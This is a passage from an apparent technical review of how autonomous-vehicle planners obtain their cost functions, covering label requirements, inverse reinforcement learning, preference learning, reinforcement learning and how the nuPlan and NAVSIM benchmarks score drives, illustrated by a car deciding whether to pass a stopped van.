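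A box stays correct for its recording, but people must revise a map whenever a road crew moves a lane or adds a signal. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024), which introduced a planner called UAD, describes boxes without tracking identities as much cheaper than detailed maps or point-by-point labels of laser scans. It also describes precise labelling of billions of examples as almost impossible.

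Having another model write the labels saves labour. *ReCogDrive* (2025) used a vision-language model, along with labels already in the data set, to generate 775,000 questions and answers about NAVSIM scenes, on subjects such as traffic lights, road markings and what other road users would do next. This is far cheaper than employing people to write the answers, but any mistakes the checks miss become training data.

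### Choosing what the cost should read

Even perfect labels don't help if the cost function ignores what matters. A person who sees a van with its hazard lights flashing and its rear doors open knows it will be there for a while. The planner may have only a box marked "vehicle, speed 0", and the box would be the same if the van were last in a queue at a red light. As with the open road and the blind bend, the same weight applies to both cases, so an engineer who sets it to stop the car from overtaking a queue will also make the car wait behind the van.

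The remedy is to add a new feature, such as whether the hazard lights are on. Someone first has to think of the feature, and then annotators have to label hazard lights in thousands of images. More annotators would speed up the labelling, but not the step of thinking of the feature.

In *Learning Navigation Costs from Demonstration with Semantic Observations*, Wang, Dhiman and Atanasov (2020) call designing such a cost by hand "cumbersome, if not infeasible" for complex tasks. Their method, a form of inverse reinforcement learning, divides the surroundings into cells and estimates the probability that each contains a car, pavement, a lane and so on. A neural network turns these probabilities into costs, and training adjusts the network until the planner tends to choose what the demonstrator did. The method learned to follow traffic rules in the CARLA simulator.

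People still chose the list of classes, although they did not have to assign a cost to pavement by hand. The method spreads each sensor reading over those classes, so a mattress in the road has to count as a mixture of them. It also cannot learn to treat a delivery van differently from a queue of traffic if both are labelled "car".

### A learned cost that still needs boxes

Zeng and colleagues' planner works directly from laser points and a detailed map rather than from a fixed list of features. Its network produces a cost volume, a stack of grids with one for each of seven moments over the next three seconds and a cost in every cell. The cells are 20 centimetres across and each grid covers about 141 by 80 metres, so each decision involves nearly two million costs. A trajectory's cost is the sum of the costs of the cells it passes through.

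Nobody could label two million costs by hand, so the network learns them by comparing the human driver's trajectory with randomly sampled alternatives. For each scene, training reduces

max over i of Σₜ [ĉₜ − cₜⁱ + dₜⁱ + γₜⁱ]₊

Here ĉₜ is the cost of the human's position at time t, cₜⁱ is the cost of the position on the i-th alternative, and dₜⁱ is the distance between the two positions. The penalty γₜⁱ is a constant if the alternative hits a vehicle or breaks a traffic rule at time t, and zero otherwise. The brackets with a plus sign turn negative values into zero.

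Suppose the human's position costs 2 and an alternative position one metre away costs 5. The result is 2 − 5 + 1 = −2, which counts as zero, so training leaves the two costs alone. If the alternative overlaps another car and γ is 10, the result is −2 + 10 = 8, and training widens the difference between the two costs.

The recording already contains the human trajectory, but computing γ requires more data. Checking whether an alternative trajectory hits a vehicle requires labelled boxes, and checking whether it runs a red light requires a map and the state of the signal. The network also trains directly on the boxes, learning to detect vehicles and forecast their movements.

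In an open-loop test, 0.78% of the learned planner's trajectories would have hit a vehicle within three seconds, compared with 2.21% for the hand-written baseline. The learned planner also crossed solid yellow lines less often and stayed closer to the human's path. However, the hand-written planner was a weak baseline because its cost map had only three values. Sadat and colleagues' 30-term planner would have been a fairer test.

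Zeng and colleagues also trained versions with parts of the supervision removed. Without the penalty γ, the collision rate rose from 0.78% to 1.40%. A version without box training reached 1.42%, but it appears to have lacked the penalty too, so removing the boxes as well made almost no difference to collisions. This suggests the boxes helped mainly by identifying which alternatives would end in a crash. Line crossings did increase slightly, from 3.26% to 3.85%.

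### A cost map without boxes

Amirloo, Rohani and colleagues use no boxes in *Self-Supervised Simultaneous Multi-Step Prediction of Road Dynamics and Cost Map*. Their network takes as input a grid in which a cell counts as occupied if the laser hit something there. It learns to predict future grids, and the correct answer for two seconds ahead is the recording from two seconds later. This training is called self-supervised because the correct answers come from the data itself.

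The cost map has no such recorded answer. The team set a target of 0 for the cells the human drove through and 1 for cells that were occupied or off the road, which leaves most of the road without a target. To fill in the rest, a second network must predict the human's manoeuvre and path from the cost map alone, so the map has to contain the information that explains the choice.

The planner can now assign a cost to a mattress because the laser hits it, even though nobody has labelled mattresses. But the grid doesn't distinguish a pedestrian from a lamp post, so the planner cannot use it to give pedestrians a wider margin. The planner also still gets the drivable area and junctions from a detailed map, which mapmakers had already labelled. "Self-supervised" here means that the researchers needed no labels beyond those in the map.

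Over three seconds, 0.84% of this planner's trajectories would have hit something, compared with 4.93% for a rule-based cost map. But the rule-based map showed objects only at their starting positions, so the comparison tests prediction as much as cost. When Amirloo and colleagues removed forecasting from another version of their planner, its collision rate rose from 1.68% to 11.14%. Prediction may therefore account for most of the advantage, as it did in the cafeteria. Amirloo and colleagues also argue that developers have avoided difficult interactions because costs are hard to tune by hand. Their tests don't measure this over-caution, because they count collisions and departures from the road but not needless waits.

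They also tried Zeng and colleagues' training formula, but the network failed to learn a usable cost map, and they suspect that one human trajectory per scene gives too little guidance without labelled detections. Zeng and colleagues managed to train a version without box training, perhaps because they had their own large data set.

### Planners trained without 3D labels

UAD needs neither 3D boxes nor a detailed map. An existing image detector finds vehicles, pedestrians and barriers in the camera pictures, and UAD keeps the detections with a confidence above 0.35. A box in a flat picture gives an object's direction but not its distance, so UAD divides the surroundings into wedges 4 degrees wide and marks the whole of any wedge containing an object as occupied. A cost function that used these labels directly would be far too cautious, since a lorry 50 metres away would block all the road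 between it and the car. UAD uses the labels only to train its network to predict which wedges are occupied and how that will change. The network then learns to drive by imitation.

With imitation alone, UAD's planned positions in nuScenes were on average 3.18 metres from the human's, and 2.43% of its plans would have hit something. Adding only the wedge labels cut these figures to 1.00 metre and 0.71%. The complete system reached 0.90 metres and 0.19%, compared with 1.03 metres and 0.31% for UniAD, a well-known planner trained on five kinds of 3D label. UAD's image detector still learned from pictures that people had labelled, but those pictures came from outside the field of driving and had already been labelled.

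UniAD and UAD differ in much more than their labels, so comparing versions of one planner is more informative. *World4Drive* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2025) reports results for LAW, an imitation planner that has versions with and without perception labels. The UAD researchers added training on 3D boxes to a planner designed to work without them.

| Planner | Collision rate with labels | Collision rate without |
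|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues: box training, no penalty in either version | 1.40% | 1.42% |
| LAW: perception labels | 0.19% | 0.30% |
| UAD: 3D detection | 0.25% | 0.19% |

The first row gives collisions within three seconds, and the others are averages over one, two and three seconds. Without labels, LAW's average distance from the human path also grew from 0.49 to 0.61 metres. Zheng and colleagues' planner, World4Drive, recovered nearly all of this loss, with an average distance of 0.50 metres and a collision rate of 0.16%. It did so using two ready-made models, one that estimates depth and one that labels objects in pictures.

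These differences are too small to show much. The nuScenes test has 6,019 samples, so LAW's loss of 0.11 percentage points amounts to about seven samples. The car is going straight in 88% of the samples, and the UAD researchers acknowledge that continuing its present motion can be good enough in those cases. Scoring conventions also affect the results more than labels do. UniAD's average collision rate is 0.31% under one convention and 0.12% under another.

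More recent planners are tested on NAVSIM, whose score out of 100 combines collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort and progress. In *ForeDrive*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a planner to imitate human drivers and to predict an abstract summary of what the camera would see up to four seconds later. It uses no boxes or maps in training and only one front camera when driving. It scored 89.9, while UniAD scored 83.4. Three training runs from different random starting points scored within 0.2 points of one another, so random variation between runs doesn't explain the difference. ForeDrive's newer image network might, because it had already been trained on a huge number of pictures. *SimWAM* (2026) reached 91.9, also with a single front camera, after adding reinforcement learning.

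So planners no longer need 3D labels to score well on these benchmarks. But the planners that don't use these labels largely lack an explicit cost function too. If one of them waits behind the van, an engineer has no weight on intrusion to inspect or lower.

### The labels left in a 2026 cost model

Abouelazm and colleagues try to keep a cost that people can inspect. Their planner generates 512 trajectories that the car could physically follow and gives each a cost between 0 and 100 at every moment, under each of six possible futures for the surrounding traffic. As in the cost volume, training requires the human's trajectory to have a lower cost than each alternative, by a margin that grows with the alternative's distance from the human's path and increases sharply if the alternative causes a collision or leaves the road.

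The planner still needs most of the labels in the table at the start of this section. Its perception network trains on boxes and map lines, and the six futures are learned from the recorded tracks of other road users. The edges of the road come from a detailed map. The collision risk comes from the planner's own forecasts, which gave a slightly lower collision rate in nuScenes than the true boxes did (0.07% compared with 0.10%), but those forecasts depend on labelled tracks.

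When the margin depended only on distance from the human's path, the planner's collision rate was 0.20% in nuScenes and 1.71% in the German recordings, which it had not trained on. Adding terms for the labelled dangers, collisions and road edges, cut these rates to 0.07% and 0.68%. Those two terms without the distance did worse than all three together, so the human example was useful as well.

Even so, the learned cost did not transfer well to the German recordings. In nuScenes, an unsafe trajectory had a higher cost than a safe one from the same scene 86% of the time. This fell to 63% there, where guessing would give 50%.

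The planner assumes the worst of the six futures for the first second of each trajectory, then averages them according to their probability. When the researchers extended the worst-case assumption to all three seconds, the collision rate rose from 0.07% to 0.19%, and the plans moved further from the human's. With no worst-case period, the rate was 0.17%. The differences are again only a handful of samples, but they don't support the idea that a more pessimistic cost is always safer.

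The training margin does not include red lights. The network might learn about them indirectly, from drivers who stop, but Abouelazm and colleagues demonstrate a more dependable method. The traffic light transmits its state by radio, and the planner raises the cost of any trajectory through the blocked part of the junction to the maximum of 100. Engineers can add such a rule without retraining the network, but they have to write it by hand, and it works only where the planner can receive the light's state.

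### Testing without labels

A planner that trains without labels still needs them for testing. *Perception in Plan* (2025) describes NAVSIM as supplying annotated maps and object boxes twice a second. Without these labels, nobody could tell whether one of ForeDrive's plans would have hit a car or left the road.

Safety checks on the road also require 3D boxes. The UAD researchers consider a collision check against predicted 3D boxes unavoidable with current technology, so they offer a version of their planner with a 3D detector attached. A company that stops using 3D boxes to train its planner may therefore still have to label enough of them to train a separate detector.

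Labelling the test data alone can take a lot of work. Abouelazm and colleagues used the German recordings, with their 725,459 boxes, only to test their planner. A tester can count collisions from the boxes alone, but to count needless waits, the tester also has to decide whether there was a safe way past the van.

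## How can an objective be learned instead of written?

An engineer who doubts her weight of 10 on intrusion can record how people deal with stopped vans, then search for weights that would make the planner do the same. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) automates this search. Planners can also learn from people's opinions of trajectories, from a score computed by fixed rules, or from practice in simulation. All of these methods still need something written by hand, such as a list of features or the scoring rules.

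### Maximum-entropy IRL

Drivers don't all treat a van the same way, and one driver may wait on Monday and pass on Tuesday. The most common form of IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008, allows for this by giving every candidate trajectory a probability. Let f(τ) now stand for the list of a trajectory's features (here delay and intrusion), and θ for the list of their weights. The cost is the weighted sum θ·f(τ), and the probability that a person chooses τ is

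P(τ) = exp(−θ·f(τ)) / Σ exp(−θ·f(τ′))

where the sum runs over all the candidates τ′. A trajectory that costs 1 more than another is about 2.7 times less likely, and one that costs 3 more is about 20 times less likely. The name comes from a property of this formula: among all probability distributions with the same average features, it is the most spread out, so it assumes as little as possible about people beyond those averages.

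Training looks for the weights that make the recorded human trajectories most probable. For one human trajectory τₕ,

log P(τₕ) = −θ·f(τₕ) − log Σ exp(−θ·f(τ′))

and the slope of this with respect to the weights is

Σ P(τ) f(τ) − f(τₕ)

Each training step compares the average features of the trajectories the model would choose with its current weights to the average features of what the human did. It subtracts the human's average from the model's and adds a small multiple of the difference to the weights. The weight on delay rises if the model's choices involve more delay than the human accepted, and the weight on intrusion falls if they involve less intrusion. The weights settle when the two averages match across all the recordings.

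### One training step with the van

Suppose the weights start at 1 for delay and 10 for intrusion, and the recorded drivers all pass the van slowly.

| Candidate | Delay | Intrusion | Cost before | Probability before | Cost after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 0 | 10 | 95.3% | 16.7 | 14.6% |
| Pass slowly | 3 | 1 | 13 | 4.7% | 14.9 | 85.4% |
| Pass fast | 1 | 3 | 31 | almost 0 | 31.4 | almost 0 |

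With the starting weights, the model's average delay is 9.67 and its average intrusion is 0.05. The drivers' figures are 3 and 1, so the slope is about (6.7, −0.95). A step of one-tenth of the slope changes the weights to 1.67 and 9.90. The intrusion weight is now 5.9 times the delay weight, which is below the limit of 7, so the car passes slowly. Nearly all of the change came from raising the delay weight, because waiting and passing differ much more in delay than in intrusion.

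The engineer's original weights gave the drivers' actual choice a probability of 4.7%. Setting both weights to zero would make all three candidates equally likely, at 33% each, so the hand-set weights predicted these drivers' choice less well than no weights at all.

If every driver passes slowly, the fitted weights keep growing. Multiplying both weights by ten leaves the ranking unchanged but makes the slow pass more probable, which improves the fit. Engineers usually prevent this growth by adding a small penalty on large weights.

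### Many weights explain the same choice

With delay weighted at 1, any intrusion weight between 1 and 7 gives the slow pass the lowest cost. If all the recorded drivers pass slowly, a weight of 2 and a weight of 6 therefore fit the recordings equally well, but they can lead to different behavior in other streets. Suppose that in a narrower street, waiting still means a delay of 10, but passing means a delay of 4 and an intrusion of 2. With an intrusion weight of 2, passing has a total cost of 8, so the car goes. With a weight of 6, passing has a total cost of 16, so the car waits.

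*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) "inherently ill-posed" because the same behaviour can be optimal under several reward functions. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) names this ambiguity as the main problem with an early version of IRL by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, which looked for a reward that scored the expert's policy above every other.

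The maximum-entropy formula reduces the ambiguity when drivers disagree. Suppose that out of 100 drivers, 80 pass slowly, 15 wait and 5 pass fast. Only one pair of weights reproduces those shares, 0.51 for delay and 1.90 for intrusion, a ratio of 3.7. But the formula treats all drivers as having the same preferences and sometimes departing from them at random. If the 15 who waited were driving lorries too wide for the gap, their waiting would still raise the learned weight on intrusion, and a small car using that weight would be more cautious than it should be.

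More varied scenes also help. If drivers pass in the first street but wait in the narrower one, their choices imply a weight between 3 and 7. But if two features always rise and fall together, no amount of data can separate their weights, and the learned cost may fail in the first place where one feature changes without the other.

A habit that all the drivers share is harder to correct, because the method can't distinguish it from a preference. If every driver in the recordings hesitates for no good reason, the learned cost will favour hesitating. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) reports that imperfect demonstrators are still a central concern in inverse reinforcement learning.

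Another objection, from Xu and colleagues, is that matching average features does not guarantee matching trajectories. A car that always leaves one metre beside a cyclist has the same average clearance as one that alternates between half a metre and a metre and a half. Their method keeps the exponential formula but trains the weights to reduce the expected distance between the chosen trajectory and the human's in the same situation.

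### Maximum-margin learning

Maximum-margin learning, the main alternative to maximum entropy, does not use probabilities. It finds the smallest weights that give the human's trajectory a lower cost than every alternative by a set margin. Zeng and colleagues' training formula is based on this idea. With a margin of 1, the weights in the van example are 0.25 for delay and 0.75 for intrusion. The slow pass then has a cost of 1.5, while waiting and passing fast each have a cost of 2.5.

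This gives a ratio of 3, but that number comes from requiring the same margin over both alternatives, not from the drivers' behaviour. If the engineer required a margin of 3 over waiting and 1 over passing fast, the ratio would be 1.9, and the car would be bolder in the narrower street. The drivers' behaviour still leaves the ratio ambiguous, and the engineer resolves the ambiguity by choosing the margins.

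Sadat and colleagues trained their 30-term cost function partly in this way. Like Zeng and colleagues, they use a larger margin for distant or undesirable alternatives, and they also enlarge it for alternatives that make a different manoeuvre. Each update considers only the few alternatives that violate the margin most, whereas maximum entropy averages over all the candidates. Because a negative weight on intrusion would reward the car for getting close to people, the updates multiply the weights instead of adding to them, so that no weight can become negative.

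### From three candidates to a real road

A car on a real road could follow infinitely many trajectories, so a computer cannot add them all up in the denominator of the probability formula. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2020) estimates the sum from a sample of trajectories that a car could plausibly drive, and reports a better match with human driving than three other popular IRL methods. Other researchers apply the formula only to the candidate trajectories their planner generates.

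*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner that uses the simpler approach, developed at the self-driving company Motional. The planner generates 50 to 150 candidate paths and scores them with a neural network trained on about 556 hours of driving in Las Vegas. The human driver's exact path is rarely among the candidates, so training uses the nearest candidate instead.

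In closed-loop tests on 1,000 recorded scenes, training on the exact human path instead of its substitute lowered the comfort score from 0.84 to 0.55, because recorded paths differ in kind from generated ones. Keeping the substitution but allowing the nearest candidate to be potentially unsafe raised the collision rate from 0.1% to 3.6%, although the human driver had done nothing dangerous in either case.

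Ordinary driving can also dominate training at the expense of the interesting cases. The car was going straight in about 90% of the scenes and stopped in 29%. The team therefore multiplied each scene's contribution to training by (1 − P)², where P is the probability the model already gives the human's choice. This weight is 0.01 when P is 0.9 and 0.64 when P is 0.2.

People still designed the network's six groups of features, which include time to collision, jerk and obedience to the speed limit. Without time to collision, the collision rate rose to 5.5%. People also designed the candidates, which all return to the planned route and differ mainly in acceleration. The researchers wanted the planner to learn to follow traffic, so they removed every recording in which the driver changed lanes or strayed far from the lane. A planner trained this way has no example of anybody driving round a van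 and no candidate that would do it, so it would wait behind the van regardless of the cost function it had learned.

Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner (2016), in *Watch This*, replaced the hand-designed features with a neural network that uses laser measurements to assign a cost to each cell of a ground grid. The training rule is the same as before, applied cell by cell. A cell's cost goes up if the model's paths cross it more often than the human's did, and down if they cross it less often. The network adjusts its internal settings to produce those changes. Training requires solving the whole planning problem again at every step, which is why IRL was long confined to small problems. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) cites a survey by Arora and Doshi that found existing methods did not scale reasonably beyond a few dozen states or ten possible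 actions.

### Learned costs against hand-tuned ones

Wulfmeier and colleagues also compared their learned costs with a hand-made cost map. Over a year, 13 people drove a modified golf cart on footpaths and cycle lanes in Milton Keynes, England. The researchers split more than 120 kilometres of this driving into over 25,000 samples, each about 15 metres long, and kept 5% for testing.

The hand-made map, which the team's vehicles were using at the time, treated unseen ground and large changes in height as obstacles. It then enlarged every obstacle by the radius of the smallest circle enclosing the cart. That circle is at least as wide as the cart is long, so the map can mark a gap between two bollards as blocked even when the cart would fit through. People had driven every test path without a collision, so any rejection by a cost map was needless and an unusually direct sign of over-caution.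 The team set the threshold to reject every path in a set of artificial collisions.

| Cost map | Drivable paths wrongly rejected |
|---|---|
| Hand-made | 44% |
| Learned, standard network | 47% |
| Learned, network that blurs fine detail | 100% |
| Learned, network that combines fine and coarse detail | 21% |

The best learned map halved the needless refusals, but the other two were no improvement, and one of them would have kept the cart from moving at all. Learning a cost can therefore make a planner more or less cautious. When a one-degree tilt in one of the laser scanners made flat ground look like a wall, the best learned map rejected 53% of the drivable paths, compared with 97% for the hand-made map.

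These were open-loop tests on recordings, with only static obstacles. A hand-made map with less padding might also have done better. The learned maps spread the cost of each obstacle over the ground around it. The researchers attribute this to people mostly driving in the middle of the path. Drivers who have plenty of room give little evidence about how small a gap they would accept.

The 2019 results of Sadat and colleagues, also open-loop, are better evidence of what learning makes possible than of how it compares with hand-tuning, because the simpler planner in their comparison also had learned weights. That planner used a single set of 30 weights. Using separate weights for each manoeuvre and each of 21 moments in the plan brought the trajectories about 25% closer to the human's. This took 1,890 weights, which the team considered virtually impossible to tune by hand. The training drivers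 were told to drive carefully, but the planner's trajectories made slightly more progress than theirs (3.78 against 3.58 on the team's measure), so it had not exaggerated their caution.

*Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) provides a closer comparison. It tests one planner with three sets of weights, keeping the candidate trajectories and the forecasts of other traffic the same. An expert chose one set by hand, and the other two were learned with maximum-margin and maximum-entropy methods. Both learned versions chose trajectories much closer to the recorded ones than the hand-tuned version did, and maximum entropy was slightly better than maximum margin. The learning took 500 steps of about 28 seconds each, or roughly four hours.

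However, the test provides little evidence about needless waiting, because it was open-loop and the researchers removed scenes in which the car averaged less than 3 metres per second, such as waits at red lights. That filter would also remove scenes of a car stuck behind a van. The researchers learned only from the tracks of the data set's own self-driving cars, because those did not include aggressive or unsafe driving, so "human-like" here means like a careful driver on the move.

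A year later, the same group's *DTPP* (Huang, Karkus and colleagues, 2023) tested a learned cost in closed loop, using 200 simulated 15-second scenarios in which the other vehicles followed their recorded paths. The simulator's score runs from 0 to 1 and combines safety, progress and comfort. Without cost learning, the planner scored 0.74. Learning the cost separately from the prediction model raised this to 0.81, and training the two together raised it to 0.89. The complete DTPP planner collided in 2.5% of scenarios, compared with 10% for the version without cost learning.

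The increase from 0.74 to 0.81 is the better estimate of what the learned cost contributed, because joint training also changed the forecasts. The planner also kept a hand-written collision term based on the distance to other road users, and without it the score fell from 0.90 to 0.85. A mostly rule-based planner called PDM scored slightly higher, at 0.91, although its designers had optimised it for this test.

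Motional still uses inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), but in a narrower role. In its *TreeIRL* planner (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a tree search first finds a set of safe candidate trajectories, and a learned scoring function then picks the most human-like one. Motional tested the planner in large-scale simulations and on more than 500 miles of roads around Las Vegas. In a planner of this kind, the learned function can reduce over-caution only if the search has already accepted a trajectory that keeps the car moving.

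### Asking people which trajectory they prefer

Preference learning shows people two trajectories, A and B, and asks which is better. The usual model of their answers is the Bradley–Terry formula, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(−cost(A)) / (exp(−cost(A)) + exp(−cost(B)))

This is the maximum-entropy formula with only two candidates. Training raises the weights on whatever features the rejected trajectory has more of.

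Suppose 80% of raters would rather pass the van slowly than wait. The cost of waiting must then exceed the cost of the slow pass by log 4, or 1.39. One comparison can't determine two weights, so the engineer also asks raters to compare passing slowly with passing fast. If 95% prefer the slow pass, the weights are 0.48 for delay and 1.95 for intrusion, a ratio of 4.1.

Unlike recordings, these questions can target the cases that the existing data leave open. If the possible weights run from 1 to 7, the most useful scene is one like the narrower street, where weights of 2 and 6 lead to different choices. In 2017, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues built a method that chooses each pair of trajectories so that either answer will rule out as many of the remaining weights as possible.

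The learned weights still apply to features that somebody designed, and raters can only choose between the trajectories they are shown. A rater watching a clip doesn't experience the delay or the danger. The passengers in the study by Basu and colleagues mostly preferred more defensive driving than their own, so learning from preferences could make a car more cautious than learning from recordings of human driving.

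Recent data sets use ratings for testing as well as training. Waymo's 2025 data set for planners that drive directly from camera images contains about 4,000 short recordings of rare situations. For its test scenes, raters scored three possible trajectories from 0 to 10. A planner receives the score of the rated trajectory closest to its own, with a deduction if the two differ by more than set tolerances. The tolerances and the deduction are written by hand. This scoring can detect a needless wait that a plain distance measure would miss, because raters can give a low score to stopping and high scores to two different ways of continuing.

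A planner can also learn from comparisons that are generated automatically rather than made by people. *An Auto-tuning Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Xia and colleagues, 2018) describes a method from the Chinese technology company Baidu that assumes a human's trajectory is usually better than a random one in the same scene. The system made 2.8 billion such comparisons, using more than 1,000 hours of expert driving. It compares trajectories only within a scene, because the differences between a motorway and a side street could otherwise hide those between good and bad driving. In simulation, the resulting cost function did better than one trained without this restriction, but the researchers did not compare it with a hand-tuned one. Most random trajectories are also clearly worse than the human's, so many of the comparisons teach the planner little about whether to wait or pass.

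### Copying a rule-based score

Abouelazm and colleagues cite research showing that a planner trained only to stay close to the human's path fails to distinguish safe alternatives from dangerous ones. One remedy is to score many trajectories with fixed rules and train a network to predict the scores.

The NAVSIM benchmark supplies the best-known score of this kind. In its original form, the score is

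no collision × on the road × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) / 12

where each item lies between 0 and 1. A plan that causes a collision with another road user or leaves the road scores zero. The numbers 5, 5 and 2 are hand-set weights.

In the van example, a plan that passes safely and comfortably gets the full score of 1. Waiting scores 7/12, or 0.58, if it earns nothing for progress and full marks for everything else. A plan that passes the van but fails the time-to-collision check also scores 0.58, so standing still is scored the same as a near miss. A planner that maximised its expected score would pass the van whenever the chance of a collision was below 5/12, or 42%, provided the pass was otherwise perfect. That is far more risk than drivers would accept. Knox and colleagues obtained similar results for hand-written rewards.

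In practice, waiting may carry no penalty. NAVSIM measures progress against what a rule-based reference planner could safely achieve, and it doesn't penalise slow progress where that planner would advance less than 5 metres. The reference planner is a version of PDM, which mostly keeps to its lane. If it stays behind the van, the score doesn't reward a network for learning to pass.

Hydra-MDP, which Zhenxin Li and colleagues at Nvidia published in 2024, learns each part of this score separately. The researchers took thousands of typical trajectories from human driving and used the benchmark's rules to calculate how each would score in every training scene. The network learns to predict those scores from sensor data, along with which trajectory the human chose. On the road it needs no labelled boxes or simulator, because it predicts the scores directly. It then combines them using weights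 the researchers tuned for the best benchmark result.

Training a network to copy existing rules saves engineers from writing rules that work on imperfect sensor data, but it preserves the trade-offs in the originals. If the rules forbid crossing the centre line, the network learns to avoid crossing it. A later version of the NAVSIM score doesn't penalise a planner for breaking a rule that the human driver also broke in the same scene, so a planner can cross the line to pass an obstacle if the recorded driver did.

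### Practising against a reward

In reinforcement learning (RL), the car follows a policy that gives each possible action a probability. Its total reward is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one time step later, and γ a discount factor just below 1. Training makes actions more likely if they lead to a higher total than the policy's average, and less likely if they lead to a lower one.

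Suppose a policy starts with the same probabilities as the first IRL model, 95.3% for waiting and 4.7% for passing slowly, and its reward is the engineer's original cost with the sign reversed. The reward is −10 for waiting and −13 for passing slowly, with an average of about −10.1. Because the slow pass is below average, RL makes it even rarer, and the car learns to wait every time. More training will not correct a badly chosen weight, because RL adjusts only the driving, whereas IRL changed the weights to fit the drivers.

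The discount factor also affects caution. If the simulator takes five steps per second and γ is 0.95, a bonus of 10 for arriving in ten seconds' time is worth 0.8 now. With a γ of 0.99, it is worth 6.1. A penalty for a collision in the next second loses much less of its value in either case, so the lower γ makes the car less likely to set off, even with the same reward function.

Fan and colleagues note that the reward usually comes from an expert or from IRL. Phan-Minh and colleagues say RL is rare on real cars, likely in part because the reward is hard to specify and traffic is hard to simulate. But RL has an advantage over learning from recordings because the car experiences the consequences of its own mistakes.

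In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), researchers first trained a planner to imitate driving in its new setting, then improved it with RL. They tested it in closed loop on 180 events, chosen according to how the original planner failed. When they rewarded each planned trajectory on its own, the planner succeeded in 78.1% of the events, down from 82.2% before any of this training. A small offset does little harm in a single plan, but the car repeats it every time it replans. When they instead moved the simulated car along after each plan during training, so that errors could build up, the planner succeeded in 95.2% of the events.

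The imitation stage was necessary too. Without it, the better RL method reached only 84.8%, and the car stalled (stopped making progress) in 14.1% of events. If stalls count as failures, they account for nearly all of the failures.

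## Do learned planners get further in simulation without more collisions?

Fewer stalls are an improvement only if they don't come with more crashes. A fair test would compare how far two planners get at the same collision rate, in closed loop, among road users who react to the car. Suppose one planner passes 60 of 100 stopped vans with two collisions, and another passes 80 with six. The second is not necessarily better, because lowering the first one's weight on intrusion might also get it past 80 vans, perhaps with fewer than six collisions. An engineer would have to adjust one planner until the collision rates matched, then compare how many vans each passed.

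Researchers rarely report whether learned planners get further in simulation without more collisions. Most report a score from nuPlan, a benchmark that combines progress and collisions in a single number, so what their results mean depends on how nuPlan combines the two.

### How nuPlan scores a drive

nuPlan is based on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. A closed-loop test starts from a moment in a recording, puts the planner in control of the car and runs for 15 seconds. In the "non-reactive" version, everyone else repeats their recorded movements whatever the car does. In the "reactive" version, the other vehicles follow a simple formula that makes them brake for a car in front of them. The planner receives a detailed map and everyone's exact position, so perception errors play no part.

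Each scenario's score is a weighted average multiplied by any penalties, which *LLM-Assist* (2024) lists in full.

| Event | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| At-fault collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist | Zero |
| One at-fault collision with an object such as a cone | Halved |
| Leaving the drivable area | Zero |
| Driving 2 to 6 metres against oncoming traffic | Halved |
| Driving more than 6 metres against oncoming traffic | Zero |
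| Too little progress (under 20% of the human driver's) | Zero |

The weighted average covers progress, time to collision, speeding and comfort. Progress is the distance the planner covers along the human driver's route divided by the distance the human covered. It is capped at 1, so a planner gets no credit for outpacing the human. Time to collision is pass or fail, with a limit of 0.95 seconds according to *Driving is a Game* (2025). A car closing on the van at 5 metres per second would still pass from 5 metres away.

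Under these rules, a car that waits behind the van for the whole 15 seconds scores zero if the recorded driver went on. A crash also scores zero, so a planner that maximised its expected score would always go, however likely a collision was. If the recorded driver also waited, the car loses no points for waiting, even needlessly. Going round the van through the oncoming lane can itself halve the score or reduce it to zero.

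A planner loses far fewer points for driving slowly than for stopping. Progress and time to collision each have a weight of 5, according to *Sequence of Expert* (2025), and *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) gives a total weight of 21. A planner that always covered half the human's distance and was otherwise perfect would score (21 − 2.5)/21, or 88 out of 100. A planner that kept up with the human but crashed in 12% of scenarios would get the same score. In *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), nuPlan's designers call the scoring an initial proposal that they tuned by hand.

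A later version of the benchmark, *nuPlan-R* (2025), adds a success rate, which is the share of scenarios with a score above zero. This doesn't separate crashes from stalls either, since both lower the rate.

### A hand-written planner wins in 2023

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared learned planners with a largely hand-written one of their own, PDM-Closed. It builds on the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula from 2000 for following the car ahead:

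acceleration = a × (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²)

Here, a is the maximum acceleration, v the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s\* the safety margin. The exponent δ sets how the acceleration decreases as the car nears its target speed. On an empty road the last term is close to zero, so the car speeds up until it reaches v₀. If the car is stopped exactly s\* behind the van, the formula gives a × (1 − 0 − 1) = 0, so the car stays there, and no term in the formula can make it steer around the van.

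While tuning IDM, Dauner and colleagues found that any single target speed made the car either too aggressive or too slow in some scenarios. PDM-Closed therefore tries five speeds, from 20% to 100% of the limit, each along the centre of the lane and one metre to either side. It simulates these 15 candidates for four seconds, assuming everyone else keeps a constant velocity, and picks the one with the best score. If the chosen candidate would collide within two seconds, the car brakes hard.

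The researchers tested it on Val14, a set of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios of 14 types.

| Planner | Reactive score | Non-reactive score |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (hand-written) | 92 | 93 |
| IDM (hand-written) | 77 | 76 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 72 | 73 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 55 | 59 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 50 | 53 |
| Replay of the human's drive | 80 | 94 |

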